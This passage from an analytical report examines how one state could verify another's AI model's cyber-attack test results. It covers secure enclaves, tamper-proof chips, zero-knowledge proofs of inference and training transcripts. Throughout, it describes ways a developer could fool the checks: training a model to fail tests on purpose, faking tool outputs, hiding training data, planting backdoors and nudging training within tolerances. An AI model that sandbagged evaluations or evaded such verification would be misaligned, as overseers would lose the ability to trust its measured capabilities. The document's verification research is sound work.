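B could insist on running the test on machines from two makers in different countries and accept the result only if both reported a pass. Hygon, a Chinese company, already sells processors with an enclave feature. Forging a pass would require compromising both makers. But A would have to load its weights onto both machines, and a leak from either would expose them.

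Suppose that each maker's chip has a probability $p$ of being secretly compromised, and that the two are independent. With $n$ makers, the chances are

$$P(\text{forged result})=p^n,\qquad P(\text{leaked weights})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 10 percent, using two makers instead of one cuts the chance of a forged result, which worries B, from 10 percent to 1 percent, but raises the chance of a leak, which worries A, from 10 percent to 19 percent. With three makers, the chance of a forged result is 0.1 percent and the chance of a leak is 27 percent.

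Another arrangement would use two linked enclaves, with A's model on a chip from A's chipmaker and B's networks on a chip from B's chipmaker. This would protect both secrets fairly well, but B would again have to rely on A's chip for evidence that a model, and not a team of hackers, was sending the commands.

The hardware is not ready either. The published sealed tests of AI models used NVIDIA GPUs, so using a second maker's processor would still leave the test dependent on an American GPU. Different chips also round numbers slightly differently, which can change a model's words and then its whole attack. The two machines would produce separate scores, so B could check only that both were above the threshold, not that they matched.

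### Open designs and random checks

If the chip maker published the chip's design, both states could check it for backdoors before agreeing to use the chip. Open-source designs already exist for the small circuit that holds a chip's keys and checks its software at start-up. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* names two that engineers could build on, OpenTitan and Caliptra.

A published design shows only what the factory was supposed to make. To find out what it did make, inspectors can take some of the chips apart. Suppose A supplies 1,000 chips. B picks 10 at random to run the test and another 300 at random to destroy, and destroying a rigged chip always exposes the tampering. A cheats successfully if at least one rigged chip is among the 10 and none is among the 300. Its best choice is to rig three chips, and then its chance of success is

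$$\frac{\binom{700}{3}-\binom{690}{3}}{\binom{1000}{3}}\approx 0.014.$$

If B destroyed only 30 chips, A's best chance would be about 11 percent.

The calculation assumes that inspectors would recognise tampering when they saw it. That is more plausible for a small security circuit than for a whole GPU such as NVIDIA's B200, which has 208 billion transistors. It makes sense to keep the part that both states must trust as small as possible and outside the GPU.

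### A chip built to be neutral

The flexHEG proposal (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee") does this. Petrie, Aarne and two colleagues wrote it in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government research funder, and they start from the difficulty of finding any institution that all the major powers would trust. They propose to add two things to each AI chip or small group of chips:

1. **A guarantee processor.** This small, open-source processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can see the data and instructions that go in and out, encrypt them, and sign statements about what the chip has done.
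2. **A tamper-proof enclosure.** If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The enclosure's alarm is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

To test A's model, the guarantee processor would hash the weights, run the agreed program and sign the score, much as an enclave does now. B would have to trust the published design, the checks on the factory that made the guarantee processors, and the strength of the enclosure, instead of relying on the AI chip's maker to vouch for the result. A GPU rigged by its maker could still compute wrong answers, but it could not sign anything itself.

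The proposal also allows the devices to enforce rules. For example, they could stop working unless they received a firmware update every few months, and a group of states could jointly control those updates. The two states would not need enforcement for a single test, and a device that only verifies would give neither state new power over the other.

Banks already use small security modules that erase their keys when someone breaks in. Building such an enclosure for a GPU is much harder, because a B200 can give off about 1,000 watts of heat, which has to get out through a barrier that nothing else can cross. The proposal suggests starting with locks, seals, sensors and cameras around existing machines, and adding stronger protection later. It also suggests using a custom network card as an early guarantee processor for a whole server.

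*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues confidently that some version is technically feasible, but estimates that the full design will take several years. The paper expressed hope that NVIDIA would soon let several GPUs share one enclave, which its Blackwell chips now do. It also predicted that American export rules would create demand by requiring secure hardware in foreign data centres, but the Trump administration scrapped those rules in May 2025.

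A and B could use the technology long before it became widespread. According to the proposal, a few prototypes would be enough for tests that several states could accept, and three machines might hold A's model. Someone would still have to watch the factory that made the prototypes, so the proposal calls for an international body to oversee their design and production. A and B would have to trust that body too, although it would never see the weights or the test.

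## Cryptographic proof of a test result

With a mathematical proof of a test result, State B would not need a chip maker's signature. State A could run its secret model on its own computers and send B each answer along with a proof that the model with the agreed hash had produced it. Engineers call this a zero-knowledge proof of inference, where "inference" means running a trained model. The weights would never leave A's building, and B could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

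### Turning a model's answer into equations

A first publishes a commitment to its weights. Checking an ordinary hash requires the whole file, so proof systems use commitments that A can open at a single point to show that one value belongs to the committed data without sending the rest.

A also needs exact arithmetic, because the equations in the proof must have one right answer. AI chips round as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order in which they add numbers, so the same weights sometimes give slightly different answers. A therefore makes a copy of the model that uses whole numbers and follows a fixed rule for every rounding.

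A then runs this copy and records every intermediate number and the equations that connect them. Most of these equations set one number equal to a sum of products. A few functions, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, don't fit this form. For those, A and B agree on a table of every permitted input-output pair, and A proves that each pair it used is in the table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves answers from Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with about 32 billion weights. For a text of 16,384 tokens, the record contains about 600 billion numbers.

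B can't check that many equations one at a time. Many systems instead use the sumcheck protocol, which convinces B that a sum is right without B adding it up (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

Suppose A has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. Label their positions with two bits, $x$ and $y$. One simple formula gives all four:

$$f(x,y)=3-x+2y+3xy,$$

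so that $f(0,0)=3$, $f(0,1)=5$, $f(1,0)=2$ and $f(1,1)=7$. The formula also has values at other points, and the protocol uses them:

1. A adds the formula up over both values of $y$ and sends B the result, $g(x)=8+x$. B checks that $g(0)+g(1)=8+9=17$.
2. B picks a random number for $x$, say 10, and computes $g(10)=18$. A now has to show that $f(10,0)+f(10,1)=18$, which is a sum of two numbers instead of four.
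3. A sends $k(y)=f(10,y)=-7+32y$. B checks that $k(0)+k(1)=-7+25=18$.
4. B picks a random number for $y$, say 6, and computes $k(6)=185$.
5. A opens its commitment at the single point $f(10,6)$, and B checks that the value is 185.

If A falsely claims a total of 18, it has to send a line other than the true one in step 1 to pass B's check. Two different lines cross at most once, so if B picks $x$ at random from about two billion numbers, the chance that it picks the point where they cross is about one in two billion. Otherwise A has to defend another false claim in the next round, and B catches the false claim at the end when the commitment is opened. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

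A can produce the proof without B present by deriving the "random" numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far. This stops A from choosing convenient numbers, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

The lines that A sends reveal a little about the committed numbers. In a zero-knowledge system, A prevents this by mixing in random values. Solberg's system doesn't do this, and he calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights.

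### From one answer to a score

Earlier researchers had touched on proving benchmark scores, mostly with methods built for one type of model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, worked out how to do it for almost any type. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that someone can check without talking to the person who made it. In their example, a company with secret weights $W$ claims a certain score on a set of questions. For each question $x_i$, the company publishes the model's answer $f(x_i)$, a proof $\pi_i$ and the hash $H(W)$. Every proof includes the same hash, so readers know that a single model answered all the questions, and they can score the answers themselves.

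The company can also keep the answers secret. It makes one more proof, $\Pi$, which shows that all the individual proofs are valid and that the marking was done correctly. It then publishes only

$$\Big(\Pi,\;H(W),\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |y_i-f(x_i)|\Big),$$

where $y_i$ is the right answer to question $i$ and the last item is the average error. A would want this version, because its attack records may contain unpatched flaws.

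Its disadvantage is that somebody has to write and check a new marking program for each kind of test. South and colleagues mention HumanEval, a set of programming problems, as a hard case. Marking an intrusion is harder still, because the mark depends on what happened to a network.

South and colleagues tested the method on small models, including image classifiers, a face generator and a small language model. Their system needs a separate proof for each token, but the model can write the whole text before any proofs are made, an approach they call "predict, then prove". A's model could attack B's networks at close to normal speed, and A could deliver the proofs days later. The attack has to use the whole-number copy of the model, but that slows it only a little. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B wrote text at 79 percent of the speed of an ordinary compressed version when handling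 32 requests at once.

Like a signed score, a cryptographically proved score doesn't show where else A uses the model. South and colleagues suggest that a customer could challenge a company to prove that a particular later answer came from the model with the same hash, but A's intelligence service would probably refuse such challenges.

### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues report in a 2026 survey that proving one forward pass (one run of a text through the model) takes close to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. They also report that a leading system for proving whole generated texts handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute on one machine.

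zkLLM, a system that Sun and colleagues published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 to prove a forward pass of Llama 2 on 2,048 tokens, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights beforehand. DeepProve, running on ordinary server processors, proved 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and 86 tokens a minute for a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million.

Suppose that A's system makes its 20 attacks and writes 500,000 tokens in each, or 10 million in all. At DeepProve's speeds, proving them would take

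$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{174}\approx 57{,}500\text{ minutes}\approx 40\text{ days}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{86}\approx 116{,}300\text{ minutes}\approx 81\text{ days}.$$

Those times apply only to models too small to be expected to break into Zero Energy. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve to measure how proving time grows with model size. A proof took 104 seconds for the smallest GPT-2 on a text of 16 tokens, and 526 seconds for a version with about six times as many weights.

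How a system handles generated text matters even more than its speed. If A used zkLLM to make a separate proof for every new token, proving 10 million tokens would take about 254 years. But a forward pass predicts the next token at every position in a text, so once the text exists, one proof can check all 2,048 positions, which cuts the time to about 45 days.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help check whether developers keep to agreed limits on the pace of AI. According to Solberg, FlashProve hides the weights and has proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 401 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reported that a startup called Attestable announced its own system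 in August.

| System | Model proved | Weights | Hardware | Tokens a second | Time for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | Server processor | 1.4 | 81 days |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | Server processor | 2.9 | 40 days |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 13 billion | One A100 | 2.6 | 45 days |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 2.6 days |
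| Attestable | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | One H100 | 53 | 2.2 days |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion | One H100 | 111 | 1 day |

Solberg calculates that FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each weight the model uses. If A's model used 100 billion weights per token, one H100 would need about six and a half days for 10 million tokens at that rate, although a model that large would need more memory than one H100 has.

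Unfortunately, the fast systems work on short texts. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, while Attestable and Sable reach about 16,000. An agent attacking a network may need to remember much more than that. Models compare each token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention, so this part of the work grows with the square of the text's length. Attention already makes up about half of Sable's work at 16,384 tokens, where a proof takes 398 seconds. An attack of 500,000 tokens has 30.5 times as many tokens and 931 times as many pairs of tokens, so 20 attacks would take roughly

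$$20\times(199\times 30.5+199\times 931)\approx 3.8\text{ million seconds},$$

or 44 days on one GPU. Solberg's GPU also ran out of memory on a text of 32,000 tokens. A could have its agent summarise its work and start afresh every 16,000 tokens, but the agent might then be a worse attacker. Some current models let most of their layers look back only a fixed distance, which would remove most of the extra work.

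FlashProve's speed counts the tokens that the model reads, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens. Checking all 10 million tokens that way would take A 10 million proofs and nearly three years. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than whether each one was the model's top-ranked token.

### Shortening the wait

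Much of the work can run in parallel, because a proof about one attack doesn't depend on a proof about another. With 20 machines, the 40 days become two and the 81 days become four. A could also split up the work on a single answer. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, does this by making a separate proof for each layer of the model. For layer $\ell$, the steps are:

1. A runs the layer, which turns its input $h_{\ell-1}$ into its output $h_\ell$.
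2. A publishes the commitments $c_{\ell-1}$ and $c_\ell$ to those two sets of numbers.
3. A proves that the committed weights for that layer turn the first set into the second.
4. B checks the proof, and checks that the output commitment of each layer is the same as the input commitment of the next.

The matching commitments stop A from combining proofs of layers from different runs. The chain of proofs goes from the question to the answer. Every layer needs two proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes each, so a 12-layer model needs about 83 kilobytes.

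Wang measured complete layers only for models much narrower than GPT-2. He estimates that one GPU would prove all 12 layers of GPT-2 one after another in about 14 minutes, and that 12 GPUs would take about two minutes. On one ordinary processor, running the layers in parallel was only 2.66 times faster because the parallel jobs competed for the same memory.

Better hardware and methods also help. Solberg's system is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM was. His GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's, which explains only part of the difference. Another part comes from leaving out the masks that hide the weights. Xia and colleagues point out that GPU provers long failed to use the fastest parts of AI chips, the units built for multiplying tables of small numbers. They reviewed 20 specialised accelerators for cryptographic proofs, of which only three had been tested on machine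 learning.

B could also ask for proofs of only a random sample. Suppose A claims ten successes, of which five are fake. A commits to all the attack records, and B then picks three of the successes for A to prove in full. The chance that B picks three genuine ones is

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}}=\frac{10}{120}\approx 8\%.$$

A would have to prove only 1.5 million tokens, which would take six days at 174 tokens a minute. But if just one success were fake, B would miss it 70 percent of the time.

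Other researchers check only samples of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only some of a model's layers and has been used on a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reveals the calculation only along a random path. Committing to the record takes about 6 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same model. But the proof includes the weights along the path, so A would hand over a little of its model with every proof.

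*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with secrecy and checks the original model instead of a whole-number copy, allowing for small rounding differences. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, checking $k$ random pieces catches the fault with probability $1-(1-\sigma)^k$. Song sets the tolerated fraction at one half by default, so a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song chose that setting to catch companies that secretly swap in a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the work wrong.

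B worries instead that a human hacker could supply the 500 most important tokens in a 500,000-token attack, or 0.1 percent of the text. Checking 105 random tokens would catch this only about 10 percent of the time, and B would need to check about 4,600 to catch it 99 percent of the time. That is still under 1 percent of the attack, but to prove a token, A also has to account for the model's work on the text before it.

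### What the arithmetic leaves out

The proof covers only the model's calculation of the output text from the input text. If A supplies the input, it can cheat and the proof will still be valid.

A could write a script that imitates the network and answers every command with "access granted". The proof would be valid because the model did write those commands, but the model would not have broken into any network. Song states that his design does not guarantee that tool outputs are true. B can prevent this kind of faking by running the network itself and signing every reply, so that A's proof can include a check of those signatures.

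A's hackers could also write the attack themselves and put it into the model's input with an instruction to repeat it. So the proof has to show that the input contained only agreed instructions, replies signed by B, and text added by the committed agent software. Song's design commits to hidden instructions in advance, and in principle A could also prove what the agent software did, though this would take more computation.

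Language models choose some tokens at random, so A could also cheat by privately generating a hundred versions of each command and sending the best. Solberg's system ties these choices to a random number supplied by the person asking, so the proof fails if A picks a different version. FlashProve doesn't check for this kind of selection.

The proof also does not detect mistakes in the test. If one of B's networks had a misconfigured router, as Zero Energy did, the proof would still confirm a success that the mistake had made too easy. A must commit to its weights before it learns anything about the networks, or it could train the model on them.

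The whole-number copy is usually a little worse than the original. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B gave a different most likely next token from the original at 13.7 percent of positions, and answered 81.8 percent of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 83.2 percent for the original. If a copy breaks into 10 networks, that is still good evidence of what A can do. A score of 3 out of 20, whether proved or signed, doesn't show the limit of what A can do, because A may have kept a better model.

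### Compared with a secure enclave

With a proof, A never has to load its weights onto a shared machine, where a physical attack might expose them. The proof can still leak information about the model. South and colleagues' system reveals the general type of model, and Song has not yet found a way to hide every detail of the architecture. Systems without masks leak more with each use. At 4,096 tokens per proof, a test of 10 million tokens takes about 2,440 Sable proofs, so about eight such tests would reach the 19,000 proofs that Solberg warns about.

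B no longer has to trust a chip maker, but it must trust the mathematics and its own checking program. Solberg puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in $10^{31}$, given standard assumptions about hash functions. Some other systems, including NanoZK, depend on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in December affect such systems. A state that could break the underlying cryptography could forge proofs, so B should prefer a system that relies only on hash functions.

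Software mistakes are a smaller problem for B than for A. Anthropic and its partners used the proof checker Lean to verify that FlashProve's protocol can't prove false results and doesn't reveal the weights, but they only tested the programs that carry it out. B can write its own checking program, and a fault in A's software can't make a false proof pass a correct check. But such a fault could reveal A's weights.

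Enclaves slow most work by less than 15 percent, while Song puts FlashProve's time at 71 to 93 times what a model normally needs to read the same text. If proving multiplied the $3,400 price of 20 attacks by that much, they would cost about $240,000 to $320,000, which a state could easily pay. The harder problem is that nobody has yet produced a proof for a single text as long as the record of a full attack on a network.

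A and B could combine a proof of inference with an enclave. With two linked enclaves, B had to rely on A's chip. With a proof of inference, A could run the model on any machine, and only B's networks would need an enclave. B could choose a chip maker it trusted to sign the replies honestly, but A would still have to trust that maker to keep A's commands secret from B.

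## Evidence about how a model was trained

A low test score doesn't show that State A's model is weak, even if a chip's signature or a cryptographic proof backs the score, because A may have trained the model to fail. Training history offers another kind of evidence. A model can't learn from data that wasn't in its training set, and nobody can do a huge training run on a few computers. If A could prove what data and how much computing power it used, State B might be able to set an upper limit on the model's ability without assuming that the model performed at its full ability in a test.

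In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) lists facts that a verifier could establish by monitoring training, including the total computing used, whether the data contained code for exploiting security flaws, and the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning. A could also prove that one set of weights came from another through stated steps. If A's secret model came from a public one, B can run its own tests on the public one.

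Facts about how a model was trained mostly support claims about the upper limit of its abilities. One genuine break-in shows that A's model can break into a network, but proof that A spent heavily on training does not.

### Training transcripts

A training transcript records how a developer made a model. It contains the settings, the data in the order of use, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The idea comes from "proof of learning", a 2021 method that let developers show that they owned a model. Shavit adapted it to rivals, who might spend more on faking a record than the honest run would have cost. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned it into a procedure and tested it. For A and B it would work like this:

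1. Before training, A hashes every item of data, then hashes all those hashes together with a short random number. The result determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the data.
2. A trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes a hash of each.
3. After the run, B picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
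4. A machine that both sides trust loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The two results never match exactly, because chips round differently. B therefore accepts a segment if the repeated weights $\hat W$ land close enough to the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved:

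$$\frac{\lVert \hat W-W_{\text{end}}\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W-W_{\text{start}}\rVert+\lVert W_{\text{end}}-W_{\text{start}}\rVert\right)}<\varepsilon.$$

Step 1 stops A from inventing an innocent training history for a finished model. Otherwise, A could train on secret data first and on approved data afterwards, a trick that *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes, and then claim that the half-trained weights were a random starting point. Step 1 makes the starting point and the order of the data depend on the data itself, so changing one character changes both, and the old checkpoints no longer match.

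According to *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), if a fraction $s$ of the segments is fake and B repeats $k$ segments, the probability that B catches at least one fake is about $1-(1-s)^k$. Suppose A's run has 10,000 segments and A added undeclared hacking training to 100 of them. By repeating 300 segments, or 3 percent of the training, B has a 95 percent chance of catching A. If A used only 10 segments, the chance falls to 26 percent. Nguyen and colleagues tested their system only on models with at most 500,000 weights. They also tried to detect fabricated runs from statistics alone, but failed when the forger had copied the statistics of a genuine run.

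Choi and colleagues found a check that takes less computation than the repeats and can run alongside them. A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just trained on. B can look for this effect in every segment using 1 percent of the data, which brings the new checks to 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training. In experiments with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, the check exposed a transcript that joined two runs and another with made-up checkpoints in the middle.

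The memorisation check can't find data that A left out of the transcript, because B doesn't know which texts to try. Repeating the segment can reveal that data was left out. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5 percent extra code from GitHub to one segment, the repeated weights visibly differed from the recorded ones. They concede that a modest amount of data hidden in a few segments would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect a planted backdoor.

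Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) confirmed this worry in *OVIG* by building an attack that nudges each training step in a chosen direction while staying inside the checker's tolerance. It can change a model's answers to selected questions while barely changing its benchmark scores. The memorisation check and the original proof of learning each missed the attack in at least one setting. Su and colleagues' method compares the gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, and no attack beat it in their tests. It added 14.3 percent overhead to training a Qwen3 model. But it assumes that a customer is checking a company it hired, and it doesn't keep the data private in a dispute.

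B faces a bigger gap with reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues' procedure doesn't cover it, because the model produces its own practice data during training, so A can't hash that data beforehand. Z.ai credited GLM-5.3's gains in hacking to this kind of training.

A transcript also contains nearly everything A wants to hide. Shavit proposes that A hand over only hashes at first, and open the real files later on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would need enough chips to repeat segments of a frontier training run. A would also have to store a lot of data, since 1,000 checkpoints of a three-terabyte model take up three petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by selecting the segments at regular points during the run, so that A can delete the rest.

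A has to set all this up before training starts. If A trained its model last year without publishing any hashes, it has had a year to prepare a false transcript. A could also train inside secure enclaves and have the chips sign each stage, but that too has to be in place from the start of training.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A cryptographic proof could replace the trusted cluster. Proving a training step is harder than proving an answer, because the proof also has to cover the calculation of how each weight contributed to the error and the correction to the weights.

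Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a system called ZKAudit that does this for small models:

1. The developer commits to every item of training data.
2. A public source of randomness sets the order in which training uses them.
3. The developer proves each step of training and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. An outsider asks a question about the hidden data or weights, and the developer answers with another proof.

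One of their questions was whether any training picture resembled a copyright holder's work. Answering it for a set of 1,020 flower pictures cost $108. A could similarly prove that nothing in its training data resembles any attack code on B's list. B would learn the model's architecture but not its weights or data. A could still train on the listed code and pass by first rewriting it until the comparison program no longer detected a resemblance.

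*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kaizen, a system that makes a new proof after each training step. Each proof also covers all the earlier steps, so the proof stays the same size however long training lasts. *Confidential-DPproof* covers a complete run, but it certifies differential privacy, a limit on how much any one training example could have affected the model.

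*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reported proofs for much larger models in less time. The system saves work by leaving the training out of the proof. The developer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them.

| System | Model and number of weights | What the proving time covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
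|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | Simple classifier, 41,000 | A whole training run | 100 hours | 100 hours | No separate proof |
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million | One step on 16 images | 15–22 minutes | 0.10–0.13 s | 1.4–1.6 MB |
| ZKAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million | One step on one image | 328 s | 0.01 s | 9 kB |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | The finished model reading 512 tokens | 41–59 s | 0.41–0.43 s | 18–21 MB |

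Kaizen has two sets of figures because those in its first version differ from those in the later version, which Liang and colleagues quote. With Confidential-DPproof, the checker has to stay connected throughout. zkLLMPoT's proving time was 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Liang and colleagues got their times by measuring parts of the calculation separately, on made-up inputs, and adding up the results. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes two to four minutes for the models in the table and roughly half an hour for the one with 13 billion weights.

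Despite its name, zkLLMPoT is a test. B could choose samples of attack code as its texts. If A's model predicts them well, it has probably learned from similar material. But A may have trained the model to predict them badly, so a poor result would leave B with the doubt it hoped training facts would remove.

Proofs of real training steps for language models are much slower. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved single steps of low-rank fine-tuning, a low-compute form of further training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adjusts small tables added beside them. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, one step on one example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments, so 10,000 steps would take one GPU one to three months. A later system, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), takes only 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs,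 or two to four days for 10,000 steps.

So A could plausibly prove that its model is a known public model plus a short, declared course of fine-tuning. Proving a full training run is far out of reach. Xia and colleagues put the work of proving a fine-tuning step at about a thousand times the work of the step itself. If that ratio held, proving a three-month run would occupy the same computers for nearly 250 years. Full training also adjusts every weight, while the fine-tuning adjusts only a few small tables.

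### From training facts to ability

Suppose A overcomes these problems and proves that it trained its model with $10^{25}$ operations, on data free of attack code. A then argues that no such model could break into B's networks in more than 10 of 20 attempts. To accept this, B needs to believe that the proved history is complete and that nobody could get a model with that history to exceed this limit.

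The history is complete only up to the moment A closes the record, because A can resume training the next day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a full account of what A's chips did could support negative claims, such as that certain operations never took place. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), recording all data that enters and leaves a cluster would supply raw evidence for such an account, though not for computers that A never declared.

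Even a complete training history is weak evidence of what a model can do. Some proposed agreements set a compute threshold, which *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines as the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Such a threshold assumes a known link between computing and ability. Shavit wrote in 2023 that scaling laws, the formulas relating a model's size and training to its performance, could not reliably predict what a model would be able to do. A model can also become more able in four ways that require little or no extra training.

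Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in predicting text about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If hacking skill followed the same trend, a computing ceiling that was right when A and B agreed on it would be eight times too high after two years. B couldn't simply use this rate to adjust the ceiling, because the estimate has a wide margin of error and measures text prediction, not hacking skill.

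**Training on a stronger model's outputs.** In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues trained a public model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's reasoning models. Its score on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems rose from 8 to 15. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. That is at most about $2.5\times10^{19}$ operations, or 1/400,000 of A's declared total. Most of the computing that produced the skill happened earlier, at Google, and would not appear in this model's transcript. The experiment tested mathematics, but B has no reason to assume that hacking is different.

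**Later fine-tuning.** Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 to post-training. The two share a base model, so a limit on the compute used to train that base model would have treated them the same. A limit on total training compute would have counted the difference, but only if someone had also recorded the compute used in post-training.

A model can perform better when it reasons for longer at run time. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score from 15 to 17 this way alone, and larger token budgets also improved results in AISI's tests on simulated networks. The weights stay the same, so no fact about how the model was trained could limit these gains.

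Leaving attack code out of the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't hack. A good training transcript could confirm Moonshot's statement that it removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model may still have learned to hack from general software work.

The inference is strongest when the model was trained with far less computing than any model known to have the ability. B could safely believe that a model trained from random weights with a ten-thousandth of the computing used by any successful model would fail. To set a ceiling on training that rules out the ability, B would need to know the least training that has ever produced it. Every improvement in algorithms lowers that amount, and A might have found one that it hasn't published.

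### What training facts add to a test

Facts about training are more useful when B can also test the model in a secure enclave, mainly because a training transcript lets B test earlier versions as well. If A trained the model to fail at hacking, it did so in some segment of training, and B could ask to test checkpoints from before that segment along with the final model. Low scores on all of them would be much stronger evidence that the model is weak at hacking than a low score on the final model alone. To fool B, A would have to hide the ability from the start or leave the suppressing segment out of the transcript, and repeating a randomly chosen segment might reveal the omission.

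Setting the starting weights from a hash of the data would also prevent one kind of undetectable backdoor. The backdoor in the theorem about random features depends on a secret pattern in the starting weights, which a trainer can't hide there if the weights must come from the hash. The trainer could still hide a backdoor in the data.

Proof that a new version was trained from a tested one lets the old test result stay useful. If A proved how much training separated the two versions, and on what data, B could decide whether to ask for another test. B could not assume that a short update had changed the model little, given how much AISI's results differed between two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

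For lower-bound claims, the most useful evidence about training would be proof from A that the data contained none of B's tasks or anything resembling them, because B could then rule out memorised answers. This matters most for public tasks, such as those CyberArena took from earlier competitions. In an enclave test, B can keep its networks secret instead.

Nobody can yet predict a model's success rate from the number of computing operations and the data used to train it, so B still has to run the model to learn whether it breaks into 3 networks or 13. Even a flawless training transcript covers only the weights that training run produced, and A may have trained another model on different computers.

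## Showing that a state has nothing stronger

State A may have trained another model on different computers, and no test of the model it hands over can rule that out. To believe that A has no system that succeeds more than 10 times in 20, State B has to accept four statements:

1. The tested model breaks into few of the 20 networks.
2. The test drew out the best the model can do.
3. The tested model is the strongest one A has.
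4. A is not running or training a stronger model anywhere else.

If any of these is false, the conclusion may be false too, so B has to multiply its confidence in each. Suppose B is 95 percent sure of the low score, 80 percent sure that the test drew out the model's best, 70 percent sure that A has no stronger model in storage, and 60 percent sure that A is not using or training one elsewhere, with each figure assuming that the earlier statements are true. B can then be only $0.95\times0.8\times0.7\times0.6\approx32$ percent sure of the conclusion.

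A signed score from a sealed machine is good evidence that the model scored low, and extra work on the model can show whether it could have done better. The other two statements are about things A has not shown. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that proving that an ability is absent may take a great deal of evidence of several kinds. B cannot search a country for a file that fits on a few hard drives. But a model has to run on chips to do anything, so B can try to account for the chips.

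### Getting the best out of the model

A model can score low through bad luck alone. A model with a true success rate of 34 percent would score 3 or fewer out of 20 about one time in 20, so a score of 3 lets B rule out only true success rates above roughly 34 percent.

Testers then have to ask how much better the model would do if people were trying to make it succeed. They can switch off its refusals, train it further on similar networks with worked solutions, try several kinds of agent software, and let skilled hackers steer it when it gets stuck. They can also keep raising the token budget until more tokens stop helping.

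The last step may never end, because AISI found that each doubling of the tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate. Suppose A's model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 25 million tokens per attack, 10 percent with 50 million and 15 percent with 100 million. If the trend continues, its success rate with $T$ tokens is

$$p(T)=0.15+0.05\,\log_2\frac{T}{100\text{ million}}.$$

The trend reaches 50 percent, or 10 successes in 20, at 12.8 billion tokens. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, that is about $29,000 per attack, which a state would willingly pay to get into an important network. The trend might flatten before then, but B could not know whether it does without paying for the longer test.

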